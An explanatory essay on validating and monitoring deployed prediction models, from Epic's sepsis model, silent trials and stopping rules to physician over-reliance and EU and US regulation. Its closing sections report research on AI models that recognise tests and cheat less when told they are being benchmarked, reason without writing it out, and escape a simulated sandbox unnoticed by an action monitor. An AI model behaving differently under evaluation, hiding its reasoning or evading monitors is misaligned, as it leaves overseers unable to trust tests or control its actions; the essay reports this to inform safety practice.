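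Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. The first version used the same coefficients at every hospital. The second combines many decision trees, which each hospital fits to its own records, and uses an international consensus definition of sepsis, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 stays in four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92.

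That looks like a large improvement, though the same study found that results still varied between institutions and that too few alerts were correct. The second problem is hard to avoid when a condition is rare, because false alarms among the many patients without it can outnumber the correct alerts. The second version also still uses data on medications and procedures, so doctors' suspicions could affect its scores.

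AUCs from different studies are hard to compare because researchers can calculate them from every prediction or from each patient's highest score. A model that gives alerts at random on 2% of days will flag about 6% of patients who stay three days and 33% of those who stay twenty. If patients with sepsis stay longer, their highest scores will seem to predict sepsis even though the alerts are random.

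### Before anyone acts on the scores

A hospital can learn much of this from a silent trial, in which the model scores live patients but staff don't see the scores. The trial uses the data as they arrive, with their gaps and delays, and records when each score appeared and when a doctor first acted. It also records outcomes that the scores haven't influenced, which the hospital can't observe once staff act on the scores.

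The trial has to last long enough to include a reasonable number of cases. To estimate the share of sepsis cases that the model catches to within 5 percentage points, if the true share is about 70%, the hospital needs roughly

1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05² ≈ 323 cases

At ten cases a week, that takes about 32 weeks. A hospital that can't wait that long can accept a wider margin, but it should know how wide it is. A silent trial also can't show how doctors will respond to alerts or whether patients will benefit. The hospital could find out by introducing the alerts on a few randomly chosen wards and comparing those wards with the rest.

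Before launch, the hospital should write down which decision the model supports and which wards, patient ages, machines and versions of the record software it is valid for. If the trial included few cancer patients, the model should not be used in the cancer ward until someone has tested it there. Ideally, the software enforces these limits, because a busy nurse won't look them up.

The hospital also needs a fallback, probably the checklist that nurses used before the model, and staff have to stay able to use it. If nobody has filled in the checklist for three years, switching off a bad model could be more dangerous than leaving it on, and staff may know this and put off the decision. Running one ward on the checklist for a week every few months would take little effort and keep the checklist usable.

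### What monitoring can see

Inputs are the easiest thing to monitor because they are available immediately. If the share of patients with no recorded temperature jumps from 2% to 30%, a device or the software has probably failed, and staff can fix it the same day. An input alarm can also be harmless, as when a ward starts to admit older patients but the model works equally well for them.

Input monitoring cannot detect concept shift, a change in P(Y | X), as long as P(X) stays the same. Suppose a sepsis model gives 10% of patients a high score, and 30% of those patients develop sepsis. Then surgeons start giving a preventive antibiotic that isn't among the model's inputs, and the 30% falls to 15%. The mix of patients and their measurements hasn't changed, so 10% still get a high score and every chart of the inputs looks normal.

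Only outcomes can show that a pattern has changed, and they arrive late. If a hospital issues 50 alerts a week, confirms each diagnosis four weeks later and needs six weeks of confirmed cases to be fairly sure of a change, it will have issued about 500 alerts by then. A bank that has to wait two years to see who defaults faces a much longer delay. Reviewing a small sample of recent cases by hand takes more time per case but gives an earlier warning.

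Treatment also makes the model's accuracy harder to measure. If a doctor responds to an alert and prevents sepsis, the records will show a false alarm, so a model that helps can appear to get worse. The hospital can't find the patients the model missed by checking only alerts, so it should also review a random sample of patients without them. As with Google Flu Trends, it should check whether the predicted risks are too high or too low, as well as whether they rank patients correctly.

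### A rule for stopping

The hospital should decide before launch what result will make it stop using the model. Otherwise someone will blame each bad month on something else, such as a flu outbreak or new staff, and the people judging that excuse will often be those who bought the model.

Suppose 30% of alerts were right in the trial, and the hospital now checks 100 alerts a month and switches the model off if fewer than 20 are right. If the true share is still 30%, this happens by chance in about 1% of months, which adds up to a 10% risk of a needless stop over a year. If the share has fallen to 15%, the rule has about an 89% chance of stopping the model in the first month. A stricter limit would catch smaller declines but cause more needless stops. If the fallback is nearly as good as the model, needless stops do little harm and the limit can be strict.

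The rule should also specify who has the authority to stop the model without asking a committee, and what has to happen before it is used again. After a stop, someone has to review the patients the model scored since its last good check, because they may have had the wrong care. After retraining or a major software change, the model is in effect new and needs another silent trial.

### Doctors who followed the wrong label

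Many organisations rely on a person to catch a model's mistakes case by case. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this safeguard in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient recovered.

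The classification was worthless because patients in both groups recovered at the same rates. In the first experiment, 70% recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated how well the drug worked in each group on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
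|---|---|---|
| Working drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Working drug: rated effect (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: rated effect (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The physicians gave the useless drug to about 23 of the 30 "sensitive" patients and 11 of the 30 others, so on average they saw about 16 treated patients recover in the first group and 8 in the second. Someone who counts successes will conclude that the label was right. To see that the drug did nothing, a physician had to compare recovery rates with and without it, but following the label had left only six or seven untreated patients in the "sensitive" group for that comparison.

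Vinas and colleagues are cautious about applying their results to real clinics. They recruited the physicians online and relied on them to report their own profession. The physicians had only a label and an outcome to go on, without the patient history they would have in practice. Nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests, and many may have assumed it had. The problem may also have little to do with AI, since an earlier experiment with members of the public gave similar results without attributing the classification to an AI.

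Reviewers seem to do better when they can check the advice against their own knowledge. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which experienced primary care doctors resisted wrong AI advice better than medical students did. This fits the experiments with the invented drug, where experience could not help. But reviewers often have no independent way to judge an unexplained pattern.

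A weak reviewer adds very little. Take a model that is wrong in 10% of cases, and a doctor who corrects 20% of its errors but also overrides 2% of its right answers. The combined error rate is

0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 9.8%

The hospital has paid for a doctor's time and reduced errors by 0.2 points. It can measure how well its own reviewers do by having them judge some old cases in which the model is known to have failed. Asking for the doctor's opinion before showing the model's answer may also help. But an analyst with a table of recovery rates should be the one to look for wrong patterns across hundreds of patients, since no individual should have to notice them from memory.

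### When one system feeds another

Monitoring gets harder when one model's output becomes another's input. Zittrain worries about this more than about any single model, because intellectual debt can build up at the points where systems meet, and nobody is in charge of those. His example involves two booksellers on Amazon in 2011. One program set its price at 99.83% of a rival's, and the rival's program set its own at 127.059% of the first. Each round therefore multiplied the prices by

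0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268

A price of $35 would pass $1.7 million after 46 rounds, roughly what the cheaper seller was asking for a book about flies. Neither seller's pricing rule was foolish by itself, and neither involved machine learning.

In a hospital, a first model might flag X-rays that show pneumonia, and a second might use the flag, along with other data, to decide who gets an urgent review. Suppose the first flags 90% of patients with pneumonia. The second sends 95% of those to urgent review, and 40% of the ones the first model missed. The share of pneumonia patients who get an urgent review is

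0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 89.5%

Then the hospital replaces a scanner, and the first model flags only 60% of them:

0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 73%

The share of patients who miss out has risen from 10.5% to 27%, although nobody has changed the second model. The second model's team may look for the fault in the wrong place, especially if another company runs the first model.

Improving one model can cause errors in a second model that uses its output. If the first model always overstates risk by 10 points, the second may learn to call for a review at a reported risk of 40, which means a true risk of 30. When the supplier corrects the bias, a patient whose true risk is 35 no longer gets a review. The second model therefore has to be retested after every change to the first, including improvements.

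A second model isn't always a good check on the first, either. If two models each miss 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both will miss only 1% of cases. But if both rely on chest drains, they will miss mostly the same patients, and the share missed by both could be close to 10%.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment. Developers of high-risk systems must test them, state their accuracy in the instructions, and collect performance data throughout each system's lifetime. Where relevant, this monitoring must cover interaction with other AI systems. Organisations that use a high-risk system must monitor it as the instructions describe, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use and tell the supplier if they have reason to think it presents a risk. The European Commission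 proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk duties, so users have to check which ones already apply to them.

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to override or stop a system and staying aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. This is a little narrower than the summary by Vinas and colleagues, who say the Act forbids AI to operate autonomously in fields such as healthcare. The physician experiments suggest that being aware of the tendency to over-rely on a system won't be enough to prevent it.

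In the United States, a 2022 law allows the Food and Drug Administration to approve a medical device together with a plan for later changes. In its guidance, the agency asks developers to describe each planned change, how they will validate it and what risks it brings. Such plans suit models that need regular retraining. Neither the European nor the American rules set a general numerical threshold at which a hospital must stop using a model, so each hospital still has to choose its own.

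### Safety tests of AI models

Before companies release an AI model, they test whether it deceives people, breaks rules or tries to escape its restrictions. They treat good behaviour in the tests as a sign of good behaviour in use. This is a correlation too, and nobody fully understands the mechanism behind it. It should hold if the model responds to the same features of a situation in tests and in use, but it can fail if the model can tell when it is being tested and behaves differently then.

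Models can increasingly tell when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models before release. In 96% of episodes in one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the institute's latest findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). This matters if the thought comes up more often in tests than in real work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found such a difference in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which showed signs of this awareness roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often in traditional alignment tests as in real conversations.

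It is less clear whether awareness of being tested changes behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of robot-control tests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes where its reasoning appeared to raise the possibility of a test, and in 39% of other hazardous episodes. However, the tasks that look most like tests may also be the easiest to refuse, and the researchers saw no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, the model's reasoning identified a simulated test in which refusing might be correct, but the robot still poured the liquid.

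Changing one line of the prompt is better evidence, because it is an intervention. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post, reports a test in which the changed line stated that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's fell only from 57% to 53%. The post describes its results as very tentative, and the comparison used a single artificial environment.

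OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) got a different result in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and right and wrong descriptions moved its score in opposite directions. Because the error can go either way, developers can't fix it by subtracting a safety margin from the test score and have to measure the gap for each model. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic has not done so. The company linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, but gave little indication of how those choices differed.

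Developers can also make tests harder to tell from real work. When researchers replayed realistic conversations, GPT-5.2 showed signs of awareness that it was being tested at rates within 2.6 times those in real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a similar approach based on AISI's everyday use of a coding agent. It adds that suspicion is less of a problem if the task itself causes it, because the same task would cause the same suspicion in real use.

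If tests are an uncertain guide, monitoring a system in use matters more, but monitoring is also getting harder. Companies often have one AI model watch another's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make this possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

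One of those properties is that a model has to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its reasoning, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. In another test, AISI told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, a restricted computing environment, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models.

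The 45% excludes the 64% of episodes in which the model refused to try, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all episodes. It was also a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly against misbehaviour that takes long reasoning or is hard to hide. But a company that monitors only actions or written reasoning now has the hospital's problem with input monitoring, because its charts can look normal after its agents' behaviour has changed. It needs to check what the agents have done, such as which files they changed and which accounts they used, and to decide in advance which findings will make it switch them off.
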